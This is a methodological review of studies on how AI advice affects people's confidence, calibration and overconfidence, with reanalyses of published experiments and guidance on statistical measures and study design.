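People who rated their technical understanding highly gave higher estimates of their scores but did not score higher. The link is weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in signed error. Someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding would overestimate their score by about 0.8 questions more than the average person in Study 1, and about 0.7 more in Study 2 (calculated here). Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small.

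A correlation with signed error shows that estimates were higher relative to scores, not necessarily that they were less accurate. Some people underestimated themselves, probably about 18% in Study 1 and 12% in Study 2 if errors were normally distributed. For them, a higher estimate would have been more accurate. The preprint's abstract also describes people with more technical knowledge as "less precise", but signed error doesn't measure how scattered their estimates were.

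An unsigned measure of error would show whether people with high technical understanding were further from the truth or only more optimistic. They were probably further from the truth. If errors are equally scattered among people with high and low technical understanding, those one standard deviation above average would miss by about 1 question more than those one standard deviation below. The corresponding difference in signed error is 1.6 questions in Study 1 and 1.3 in Study 2 (all calculated here, assuming normally distributed errors). The assumption of equal scatter still needs to be checked against the researchers' public data.

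In Study 2, people who claimed more technical understanding tended to have lower AUCs, which suggests they were not just more confident overall but also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This correlation was weaker and not significant in Study 1. In Study 2, it may partly reflect how people used the slider, because those with higher average confidence also had lower AUCs, as would happen if they gave many answers the same rating near the top.

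It is also unclear what SNAIL measures, because people who think they understand AI don't necessarily score well on tests about it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies, with 2,765 participants in total, that measured both self-rated and tested knowledge in the same people. The pooled correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, which was not SNAIL. In the largest study, the reported correlation and p-value don't match. Even with these limitations, the result is hard to reconcile with treating self-ratings as a measure of knowledge.

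A study of teachers found slightly more agreement between self-ratings and test results. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan to rate themselves on 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and to answer 25 multiple-choice questions set in classroom situations. Correlations between parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, according to Verí. Some groups of teachers rated themselves above their test results and others below.

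If SNAIL partly measures how favourably people see themselves, a link with overestimation is unsurprising. Someone who rates their own technical understanding generously will probably be generous about their test score too, with or without a chatbot. Study 2 could have tested this, but its unaided group didn't fill in the questionnaire. People also answered SNAIL after the problems, so thinking they had done well may have led them to rate their AI skills more highly. Welsch may still be right that technical knowledge of AI gives people confidence without helping them use it well, but the studies would have had to test people's knowledge to support this.

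Live Science's *The more that people use AI* turns the finding into a claim about how much people use AI, and says that the most experienced users put too much faith in its answers. But neither study reports how often participants used AI in daily life. Practical application, the part of SNAIL closest to experience, correlated with signed error at only 0.05 and 0.09, and neither correlation was significant.

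## Experiments that control the AI's advice

In the law-school studies, participants decided what to ask ChatGPT, and the researchers did not control whether its answers were right. Someone who ended up overconfident might have trusted a wrong answer, or might have been just as overconfident without it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by choosing at random which questions get correct advice and which get wrong advice. Any difference in people's confidence between the two sets of questions should then come from the advice.

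Researchers can also measure the same person before and after the advice, so that differences between people no longer matter. Advice increases bias only if it raises average confidence by more than it raises the share of right answers. The experiment still needs a control group that answers twice without advice, because people change their minds, and someone whose first confidence rating was unusually low will tend to give a higher one the second time even without advice.

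### Before and after seeing a model's answer

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used this design with 1,161 people, who each answered ten yes-or-no questions. Software generated the questions from facts in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. For example, it could turn the entry that Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami into a question about whether he did. Participants gave an answer and estimated the probability that it was correct, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. They could then revise both.

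Before revising their answers, one group saw an answer from a language model chosen at random from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. Another group saw the model's answer and how confident it was, and the control group saw only their own first answer. Participants rated their confidence in their own answers, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked about confidence in the model's answers. The table shows averages before and after revision. The bias column was calculated for this report from the other two columns.

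| Group | Share right | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | +3.3 → +4.0 |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | +3.7 → +8.7 |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | +6.1 → +14.6 |

Compared with the control group's change, showing people the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 points and their bias by 4.2 points. Showing them both the answer and the model's confidence raised accuracy by 7.1 points and bias by 7.6 points. The two kinds of advice differed significantly in their effect on bias (p = .011) but not on accuracy (p = .213).

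People who saw the model's confidence were about as accurate as the three models, which averaged about 70% on these questions. The models' stated confidence averaged about 92%, and people's own confidence moved roughly two-thirds of the way towards it. The 70% and 92% averages were calculated for this report.

Sun and colleagues left out 203 people, apparently those who gave confidence below 50% on most questions. Such ratings make little sense on a yes-or-no question, because they imply that the other answer is more likely to be right. But with these people included, bias before any advice would have been about 1.5 points instead of 4.4 (calculated here from the averages for each question), so the claim that advice doubled or nearly tripled bias depends on the exclusion.

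The AI may also have influenced the "before" answers. People who saw the model's answer and confidence made their first attempts faster than the other groups, but not on the first question, which suggests they came to expect help. If they also tried less hard, comparing before with after would overstate the benefit. In their final answers, people with advice were only 3.8 or 4.7 points more accurate than the control group, and their bias was 4.7 or 10.6 points higher (calculated here). Chance differences between the groups could also explain part of this.

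### Who gained confidence, and on which questions

Most of the change came from answers that people were unsure of. When their initial confidence was at or below the median, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and bias by 7.0. With the model's confidence shown, the increases were 11.9 and 14.1. When initial confidence was above the median, accuracy rose by 2 or 3 points and bias by 1 or 2. Sun and colleagues call people in this group "immovable", but confidence that starts at 90% or 100% also has little or no room to rise.

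They also say that advice nearly tripled or more than quadrupled bias on the low-confidence answers. They appear to have calculated this from the overall starting bias of about 4 points, which is probably too high for this subset. In a related experiment with the same questions, when people reported 50% confidence, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident on their least confident answers.

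The next table also splits the answers by the model's confidence. It covers people who saw only the model's answer, and each figure is the effect relative to the control group. The confidence column was calculated for this report by adding the published effects on accuracy and bias.

| Person's first confidence | Model's confidence | Share right | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
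| Low | 90% or below | −3.8 | +15.0 | +18.8 |
| Low | Above 90% | +15.1 | +15.7 | +0.6 |
| High | 90% or below | −4.9 | +2.2 | +7.1 |
| High | Above 90% | +5.1 | +3.1 | −2.0 |

Unsure people gained about 15 points of confidence from the AI's advice, whether the model was very confident or less confident. When the model was very confident, it was right nearly 80% of the time, so the gain was justified. When it was less confident, it was right only about half the time, and people became more confident but less accurate. The average 4.2-point rise in bias therefore combines almost no change on some questions with a large increase on others.

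Showing the model's confidence partly helped people distinguish the two kinds of advice. When they saw it, unsure people gained about 30 points of confidence from very confident advice and 20 from less confident advice. But the very confident advice raised their accuracy by 21 points, while the less confident advice lowered it by 3.

### When added bias outweighs added accuracy

Whether people are better off with more accuracy and more bias depends on what they do with their answers. Sun and colleagues analyse this with a model in which a person picks an answer and then decides how much to invest in it:

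expected payoff = p × π × e − c(e)

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, e is the investment, π is the return on each unit invested if the answer is right, and c(e) is the cost, which rises faster as e grows. The person believes the chance is p + b, where b is their bias, so an overconfident person invests too much.

If the investment is fixed, bias does no harm and better advice always helps. If people can vary it, more bias means more waste. Even a rise in accuracy alone can then make them worse off, because it encourages people who already invest too much to invest still more. If bias rises by α points for each point of accuracy, a small change of this kind lowers the expected payoff when:

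e < (1 + α) × b × e′

The term e′ is how quickly investment rises with the believed chance of being right. Sun and colleagues say that added bias could "easily" outweigh added accuracy, but their own results make this hard when people adjust their investment gradually. For the group that saw the model's confidence, investment would have to rise by more than about 5% for every 1% rise in the believed chance. If the cost is proportional to e², investment rises by only 1%, and the expected payoff is proportional to p² − b². It would have increased by about 21% in that group. (Both results were calculated here from the group averages.)

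The same advice can help someone who has to answer anyway and hurt someone who has to decide whether the answer is safe to use. Suppose acting on an answer gains £1 if it is right and loses £4 if it is wrong, so that acting is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. At the group's average confidence before advice, 68.5%, a person would do nothing and lose nothing. At the average after advice, 84.5%, they would act, be right 69.9% of the time and lose about 50p per answer on average.

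### Correct and faulty advice at random

The models in that experiment made their own mistakes, possibly on questions that were also hard for people. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) decided at random whether the AI would be right. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

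Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Study 1 gave 238 people access to the AI, while 121 worked without it. Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The table gives accuracy separately for correct and faulty advice, including questions where people could have used the AI but did not. In Study 3, everyone had the AI for six questions and worked without it on one.

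| | No AI | Correct advice | Faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, share right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 1, confidence | 65.3% | 77.0% (one rating covering both kinds) | 77.0% (the same rating) |
| Study 3, share right | 52.7% | 74.4% | 37.7% |
| Study 3, confidence | 77.5% | 82.2% (average over both kinds) | 82.2% (the same average) |

Study 1 asked for confidence only once, at the end, so it can't show how sure people were of any one answer. But some people, by chance, got more faulty advice than others. Each time the AI gave a faulty answer instead of a correct one, people's accuracy on the seven-question test fell by about 5.6 points (this report's calculation). Their average confidence fell by only 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 2.9. Overall confidence therefore fell at most about half as much as accuracy.

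Study 3 measured confidence after every answer and found no significant difference between correct and faulty advice (p = .682). The difference was probably no more than 2 or 3 points in either direction, according to this report's calculation, which assumes that the published regression used standardised ratings. Accuracy was 37 points higher with correct advice. If confidence was 82.2% in both cases, bias was about +8 points with correct advice and +45 with faulty advice.

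Averaged over both kinds of question, bias was +26, almost the same as the +25 without AI. The AI had made people far too confident on half the questions and much better calibrated on the other half, so average bias alone would wrongly suggest that it made little difference. Confidence ratings still somewhat predicted accuracy when the AI was available. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds of being right, after adjusting for whether the advice was correct.

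### What "followed wrong advice 80% of the time" means

When people in Study 1 consulted the AI and its advice was faulty, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. But people consulted the AI on 52.8% of the questions with faulty advice, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all questions with faulty advice (calculated here).

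People can also follow advice without it changing their minds. The faulty advice gave wrong answers that tempt people anyway, and people without AI got more than half of the problems wrong. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, which we estimate is about 27 points on the questions where people consulted the AI. Our estimate assumes that access to the AI made no difference when people didn't consult it. Most of the 80% who followed the faulty advice would therefore probably have answered wrongly without it.

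Study 3 also tested whether people resist faulty advice better when they earn money for right answers and learn after each question whether they were right. People given payment and feedback rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those given neither. But they also got more questions right without the AI, 64.2% compared with 42.4%. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 19 points with payment and feedback and by 12 without, relative to each group's performance without AI (calculated here). The difference between these drops could be due to chance, because each person answered only one question without AI. Still, the higher rejection rate isn't clear evidence that payment and feedback improved how people handle AI advice specifically, rather than how well they reason in general.

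### Advice that is nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that the AI would get wrong. In their five experiments, reported in July 2026, 3,132 participants were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

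The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash as the AI, partly because it was easy to build into the survey. In Study 1a it answered live. In the later studies, people who asked for advice saw one of three stored answers to each question, except in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically. In some conditions of Studies 2 to 4, people earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer.

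| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, with payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
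| Study 4, with payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI advice was available, people almost stopped declining to answer. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone. Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among those with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

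The low accuracy with AI is close to what people would get by copying its answers. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the stored answers as incorrect, but one gives the colour of a turtle as green, which their marking scheme accepts. Another gives the team's uniform as white with dark blue trim, and the scheme accepts "white". Someone who copied every answer would get about 6% right, or 11% if the second answer also counted (calculated here). Actual accuracy without payment was 7% to 11%.

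Payment helped somewhat. When people could choose whether to see advice, payment reduced how often they asked for it, from 5.4 questions to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. It also raised accuracy with the AI by 5 to 7 points in all three studies, including Study 4, where people could not avoid the advice and so must have rejected it more often. Payment did not significantly increase declining in Study 2, which explained the payment only once, but in Study 3, which included a reminder with every question, declining increased both with and without AI.

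The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three studies supported this. Even when paid, participants with AI still answered too often. They lost an average of about 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost 3 to 7 cents (calculated here). Declining every question would have cost nothing. These payments rewarded right answers, unlike the bonus in the law-school study, which rewarded accurate estimates.

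### How the choice of questions determines the bias

In Study 2, confidence with AI exceeded accuracy by 66 points. This gap depends on how often the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how much people who use AI overestimate their accuracy in general. Someone who always copies an AI's answers with 76% confidence has a bias of +66 points if the AI is right 10% of the time, zero if it is right 76% of the time, and −19 points if it is right 95% of the time.

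Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting made a similar argument about ordinary quiz questions in 1991. People learn from experience how reliable clues are. For example, a city with a well-known football team is often larger than one without. If researchers pick questions on which such clues mislead, people whose confidence matches their accuracy on the questions they normally meet will look overconfident. Peter Juslin argued the same. The later review by Juslin and colleagues found less overconfidence on randomly drawn questions, which fits this argument.

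People using a chatbot can take a fluent, specific answer as a clue that the answer is right. How much confidence this clue justifies depends on how often such answers are right for the questions people normally ask. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions for which the clue would be unreliable, and they say explicitly that they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. When they tried the film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on one question but were often right on the others. People using those models with the same confidence would have been much less biased.

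Shaw and Nave's results show that the researchers' choice of how often the AI is right can determine whether bias is larger or smaller with the AI than without it. If people's confidence and their use of the AI didn't change with its accuracy, bias in Study 3 would be larger with the AI when it was right less than about 54% of the time, and smaller when it was right more often. In Study 1, the threshold would be about 66%. (Both thresholds were calculated here from the averages above.) The AI was right about half the time, so the studies were likely from the start to find more bias with it than without it.

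Sun and colleagues used questions that fall between these cases. The questions were generated and unlikely to appear in the models' training data, but they were not chosen because the models had failed them. The models were right 62% to 81% of the time, and their stated confidence averaged 85% to 96%. People who mainly ask a model questions it usually answers correctly would gain more accuracy for the same rise in confidence.

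This objection applies to the size of the bias but not to every finding. A person who knew that the AI was usually reliable would still do better by noticing when it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave found that people's confidence hardly depended on whether the AI was right. An AI's general reliability also doesn't justify 76% confidence about minor details of an obscure film. But experiments in which the advice is always wrong can't show how well people tell good advice from bad.

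### What counts as an answer

Letting people decline questions also makes their accuracy depend on whether declined questions count. Marcoccia and colleagues seem to count them as not correct, though they don't say so directly. Only one person in Study 3 and nobody in Study 4 lacks an accuracy figure. If accuracy covered only the questions people answered, anyone who declined all six would have no figure, so more people would probably lack one.

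The table shows Study 2 without payment both ways. The shares of wrong answers and the last row were calculated here.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 10% |
| Wrong | 55% | 89% |
| Declined | 17% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 33% | 10% |

Across the three studies that report accuracy, people with AI were right about a third as often per question asked and about a quarter as often per answer given. The per-question comparison suits a test in which every question needs an answer, while the per-answer comparison is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust an answer they have received.

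The effect of payment also depends on whether accuracy is calculated over all questions or only those people answered. In Study 3, people working without AI got 28% of all questions right when unpaid and 27% when paid. But they declined to answer more often when paid, so the share of their answers that were right rose from about 41% to 45% (calculated here). They may have become better at choosing which questions to answer, which the overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

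Study 2 asked "How confident are you about your answer?" after every question, even when people had declined to answer. Someone who wrote "I don't know" might rate 0 because they have no answer, or 100 because they are certain that they don't know. If these ratings were all 0, people without AI were about 2 points overconfident in the answers they gave, and if the ratings were all 100, people were about 18 points underconfident. People with AI declined so rarely that they were about 65 points overconfident either way (all figures calculated here). The difference between the groups is therefore large in both cases, but it is unclear whether people without AI were overconfident or underconfident.

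Press coverage can make the results harder to follow by combining studies. The Next Web reports that payment raised the share of questions people declined to answer with AI from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% without AI. The 3% and the 44% match Study 1b, which had no payment, and the 8% matches Study 3. In Study 3, payment raised the share declined with AI from 2% to 8%, and people without AI declined 32% of questions without payment and 41% with it.

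### Whether asking for confidence changes the answers

People without AI or payment declined to answer 17% of questions in Study 2 but 32% in Study 3. The procedure was the same for both groups, except that Study 3 did not ask for confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that asking for confidence encouraged people to guess. That would make sense, since people who can rate their confidence in an answer at 10% can show they are unsure without declining.

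The gap is about four standard errors (calculated here), so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers recruited the two samples separately and did not randomly assign people to rate their confidence or not. In Studies 1a, 3 and 4, none of which asked for confidence, between 32% and 36% of people declined, compared with 44% in Study 1b. This makes it more plausible that asking for confidence affected the rate, but does not prove it.

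If asking for confidence caused the difference, it led people to give many more wrong answers and no more right ones. The share of right answers was 28% in both studies, but the share of wrong answers was 55% in Study 2 and about 41% in Study 3 (calculated here). The average confidence of 29.6 without AI would then partly reflect guesses that people made only because they could mark them as guesses. Asking for confidence would also make the AI's effect on declining look smaller, because people without AI would already decline less often. The AI reduced declining by 16 points in Study 2, compared with 30 in Study 3.

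## Designs and analyses that make a comparison sound

Researchers should choose a measure that fits their question, and they should choose it before they see the data. A manager deciding how much checking to pay for needs to know whether staff expect too few mistakes, while an editor with one hour to check a report needs to know whether its author can point to the doubtful passages. In the second law-school experiment, which group looked better depended on the measure.

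| Question | Measure | Main weakness | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people expect too many right answers, or too few? | Signed error | Opposite errors cancel out | Unsigned error |
| How far off is a typical person? | Unsigned error | Luck in the scores raises it | Signed error |
| Can others take "80% sure" at face value? | Calibration curve | Needs many answers at each level of confidence | Bias |
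| Can people pick out their wrong answers? | AUC | Tends to rise with the score | Score, and the number of people without an AUC |
| How well do people use the evidence they have? | Meta-d' ÷ d' | Needs two-choice tasks and about 100 answers per person | AUC and d' |

### Choosing the groups, the questions and the wording

People who choose to use an AI may differ from people who don't. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that confidence was less closely related to performance among people who asked for advice. In a second study, exposure to advice did not weaken that relationship. The paper concludes that the decision to rely on advice weakens it, but people who were already poor judges of their work may have asked more often. Assigning individuals at random to work with or without AI rules out this explanation. Assigning whole sessions,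 as Rotter and colleagues did, leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

A study of AI users should include its own comparison group of people working without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices were overconfident both with and without language models, so studying only the AI users might have led researchers to attribute the overconfidence to the models. The paper also reports better calibration with AI, because the AI group consistently scored higher at confidence levels above 40%. But when an overconfident group gets more answers right, its calibration curve moves towards the diagonal even if its members are no better at telling which of their answers are right.

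A study that compares judgments before and after advice needs a control group that also answers twice, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. An unaided pre-test before random assignment is also useful because it measures skill before the AI can affect it.

To measure how overconfident people are in practice, researchers need to draw questions at random from the tasks people bring to an AI, not choose questions that a model gets wrong.

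Researchers can also equalise scores by adjusting difficulty, for example by giving a harder question after each right answer and an easier one after each mistake. Fleming and Lau describe this as one way to keep performance from affecting AUC. In a study with an AI, the aided group gets harder questions, which removes the AI's usual benefit. The comparison then shows how well people judge themselves at equal accuracy, but it doesn't show what happens when an office adopts a chatbot.

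Both groups should answer the same self-assessment question at the same point. "How many of your 20 submitted answers are correct?" works with or without AI, while "How many did you solve?" might lead some AI users to leave out the chatbot's answers. Maier and colleagues similarly showed every group a scoring reminder in the same place on the screen and varied only the points on offer. They also instructed the model that wrote the feedback notes never to recommend using the assistant less, because participants might have obeyed without understanding their own learning any better. A warning that most people are overconfident could similarly lower everyone's estimates without helping anyone find a mistake.

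### Estimate and score before their difference

Suppose people without AI score 10 and estimate 14, a signed error of +4, while a group with AI has a signed error of +2. If the AI group scored 12 and estimated 14, the AI improved their work without changing their estimates. If they scored 10 and estimated 12, the AI made them more cautious but no better at the task. Readers can't tell which happened if a paper reports only the signed errors.

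*Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) makes the same objection to difference scores in research on organisations. A difference of zero can mean that both numbers are low or that both are high. Difference scores can also produce false findings when researchers use them to predict something else. Many studies had reported that employees are more satisfied when a job exceeds their expectations. When researchers analysed experiences and expectations separately, satisfaction depended on the experiences, whatever people had expected. Similarly, signed error might predict less checking only because people with high estimates check their work less, whatever their scores.

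Sorting people into overestimators, underestimators and accurate judges weakens the analysis further. Edwards notes that cutting a normally distributed difference into three equal groups loses about 26% of the variance it could explain, which reduces statistical power as much as dropping about 28% of the participants.

A regression can keep the estimate and the score separate:

estimate = a + b × score + c × AI + d × AI × score

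A regression can compare the groups' estimates of their own scores using the equation estimate = a + b × score + c × AI + d × score × AI, where AI is 1 for people who had it and 0 for the rest. Here b is how much the estimate rises with each extra right answer for people without AI, and d is how much that slope differs for people with AI. If the researcher subtracts the overall average from every score, c is the difference between the groups' estimates at that average score. Comparing the groups' signed errors directly assumes that b is 1 and d is 0.

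*The Illusion of Knowing in College* shows that comparing groups only at the average can miss a difference between them. It compared students who had practised assessing themselves with a control group. At the average grade, the two groups' errors in estimating their grades did not differ significantly (p = .636). However, the relationship between grade and error differed between the groups (p < .001), so the association between practice and error depended on the student's grade.

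Using signed error as the outcome is harmless if the regression also includes the score, because the coefficient on the score becomes b − 1 while c and d stay the same. McCormick and Bauer (2024) show a similar equivalence in studies of change over time, where models that look different contain the same information.

Another approach is to predict each person's confidence from their accuracy and treat the residual, the difference between their actual and predicted confidence, as overconfidence. *No Evidence for a Relationship Between Hair Testosterone Concentrations and 2D:4D Ratio* did this with a 24-question general knowledge quiz. Because these residuals average zero by construction, they can show who is more confident than others with the same accuracy, but not whether people in general are overconfident.

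Adjusting for the score causes a problem in AI studies, because the AI changes the score. People who score 13 with a chatbot may be less skilled than people who score 13 alone, so c isn't the causal effect of AI, even in a randomized study. The simple difference in average signed error avoids this problem, as does an analysis that adjusts for a pre-test.

### Luck in the scores

Regression also assumes that the score measures ability without error. Suppose everyone correctly estimates the average score they would get over many such tests, and using an AI raises that average by 4 questions. If 60% of the variance in scores within each group reflects real differences in ability and the rest is luck, the regression gives a slope of 0.6 instead of 1. It therefore predicts that estimates will rise by only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 questions. They rise by 4, so AI users appear to overestimate by 1.6 questions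 more than others with the same score, although nobody has misjudged their ability.

The share of variance that isn't luck is the score's *reliability*, and it can be much lower with AI. On a 20-question test with an average score of 13, reliability is about 0.75 if scores have a standard deviation of 4, but only about 0.29 if an AI narrows the standard deviation to 2.5. (Both values were calculated here, assuming equally hard questions.)

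Dividing the slope by the reliability corrects it in a simple case like this one. Edwards (2009), in *Latent variable modeling in congruence research*, discusses a more general solution, which treats ability as a hidden quantity that the test measures imperfectly. Measuring skill on separate questions, as McIntosh and colleagues did, also helps, but luck still affects those scores.

### Models of single answers and capped estimates

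When people rate each answer, a *multilevel model* can use all the ratings while keeping track of who gave them and for which question:

confidence = a + b × right + c × AI + d × AI × right + person + question

Right is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose people working alone average 75% confidence in right answers and 60% in wrong ones, and AI users average 85% and 80%. Then c is +20, because AI users are 20 points more confident in their wrong answers. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrinks from 15 points to 5, so d is −10. The person term allows for people who rate everything highly, and the question term allows for questions that mislead everyone. The model should also let the gap vary by person, or the results will look more certain than they are. People with perfect scores stay in this analysis, whereas an AUC analysis has to drop them, but their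 answers provide no information about their own gap.

A correlation that ignores who gave each rating can be misleading. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* measured calibration as a correlation across all trials and participants, because each person completed only four tasks. If one person did four good pieces of work and rated them all 90, and another did four poor ones and rated them all 50, the correlation would be high even though neither could tell their better work from their worse.

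Somatori and Kunisato go further and model each person's chance of being right:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In this model, a person's confidence ratings vary around 100 times their chance of answering correctly, plus their bias. Someone with a 70% chance and a bias of +10 would give ratings around 80. The less their ratings vary around that level, the higher their metacognitive ability. Because the model compares confidence with a chance instead of a 0-or-1 outcome, it doesn't penalize someone for reporting 70% when their chance is 70%. But it gives no credit for noticing a slip, because confidence depends only on ability and difficulty. To use the model with a chatbot, researchers would also have to estimate each question's difficulty separately with and without the AI.

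Researchers need to decide how to treat estimates at the top of the scale. A *censored* model, such as Fernandes and colleagues' model, treats an estimate of 20 out of 20 as "20 or more". This makes sense for measuring optimism, because a capped scale can hide part of a change. Suppose people's optimism would produce estimates averaging 18, with a standard deviation of 3, if the scale had no upper limit. Capped at 20, their estimates would average 17.5. If an AI raised the underlying average to 20, the capped average would be 18.8, so a rise of 2 would look like a rise of about 1.3 (calculated here, assuming a normal distribution). For measuring how wrong people's stated beliefs are, an estimate of 20 should be left as it is, because nobody believes they got more than 20 out of 20 right.

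### Comparing effects, and claiming that there are none

In the fractions experiment, people who practised with the assistant alone had a signed error 0.40 higher than people who practised without AI, a significant difference when tested on its own (t = 2.1, p = .04). Their AUC was 0.05 lower, but this difference wasn't significant (t = 1.1, p = .28). These results don't establish that practising with AI affects bias but not discrimination, because a non-significant difference isn't evidence of no effect.

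That conclusion needs a *direct test* of whether the two effects differ. In standard deviations, the assistant raised signed error by 0.25 and lowered AUC by 0.17. The sizes differ by only 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.20, so the data give no reason to think that one effect is larger. (All these figures were calculated here, assuming that chance errors in the two measures are unrelated. With the individual data, researchers could allow for any relationship.)

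The same mistake is easy to make when comparing treatments. Maier and colleagues found that feedback reduced requests for complete answers but found no evidence that the reward did. In their check using each person's average, feedback lowered such requests by 5.05 percentage points (p = .006) and the reward lowered them by 3.28 (p = .0501). The difference of 1.77 points is only about 0.6 standard errors (calculated here), so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports using feedback, but it doesn't show that feedback works better than the reward.

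A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups are the same. To test for that, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. They decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. To show equivalence at the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie inside the chosen limits.

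Suppose half a question is the smallest difference that matters in the fractions experiment. The 90% interval for the 0.40 difference runs from 0.08 to 0.72, which extends past that limit, so the study can't show that the assistant left signed error essentially unchanged. The assistant-only group and the group with both feedback and reward differed by 0.02. That interval, from −0.33 to +0.29, is inside the limits, so those two groups count as equivalent. (Both intervals were calculated for this report.) In the second law-school experiment, the groups' signed errors would count as equivalent with a limit of one question, but not half a question.

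Using several measures makes a false positive more likely. With six independent measures and no real effects, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual threshold of .05. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .008 for six. This is stricter than necessary when measures overlap, as signed and unsigned error do.

Naming one main measure before collecting data avoids much of the statistical power lost by correcting for many comparisons, because the other measures can then be exploratory. Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition, which makes 136 possible pairs. One measure was significantly less precise than each of the other 16 in both datasets he used. After correction for 136 comparisons, 15 of those 16 differences remained significant in the dataset with 70 people, and none did in the dataset with 22.

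### Paying for honest answers

Paying people for accurate self-assessment only helps if they earn the most by reporting their true confidence. A payment that falls with the squared gap between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score, meets this condition. If the payment falls with the absolute gap instead, people can earn more by giving ratings more extreme than their true confidence. The squared rule assumes that people want the highest average payment, but those who dislike risk may move their ratings towards 50% to avoid a large loss. The lottery that Fleming and colleagues used reduces this problem because every rating leads to a gamble for the same prize.

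Paying people for an estimate close to their score, as in the second law-school experiment, rewards accuracy about the total, not about each answer. The best estimate to give depends on the exact payment rule. Suppose an AI user thinks there is a 40% chance that the chatbot was right every time, for a score of 20, and a 15% chance each of scoring 12, 13, 14 or 15. Their expected score is 16.1. The table, calculated for this report, shows the whole-number estimate that would earn them the most under each rule.

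| Payment rule | Best estimate | Average signed error if their beliefs are right |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus only for the exact score | 20 | +3.9 |
| Bonus for coming within 3 | 17 | +0.9 |
| Payment falls by the same amount for each question off | 15 | −1.1 |
| Payment falls with the squared error | 16 | −0.1 |

Someone may suspect that an AI is either very good at a task or not. A bonus for estimating the exact score they will get with its help could make this person look badly overconfident even if their beliefs are sound. Paying only for how close an estimate is to the actual score also lets people earn the bonus by deliberately answering every question wrong and estimating 0. Paying for correct answers as well makes that less attractive.

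Both groups need the same incentive rule. *Overconfidence is universal?* measured overconfidence with and without incentives in Canada, Hong Kong and Japan, and reports that it varied systematically with the incentives.

### Simple indices or models

Researchers disagree about how much modelling these comparisons need. Studies of people working with AI mostly use signed error, agreement counts and AUC. Readers can understand these measures and often recalculate them, and the measures require few assumptions about how people form their confidence. However, they don't separate self-knowledge from performance. McIntosh and colleagues object that a single estimate of a total can't measure metacognition adequately, because an accurate estimate may be a lucky guess. Fleming and Lau prefer meta-d' because researchers can compare it directly with d'.

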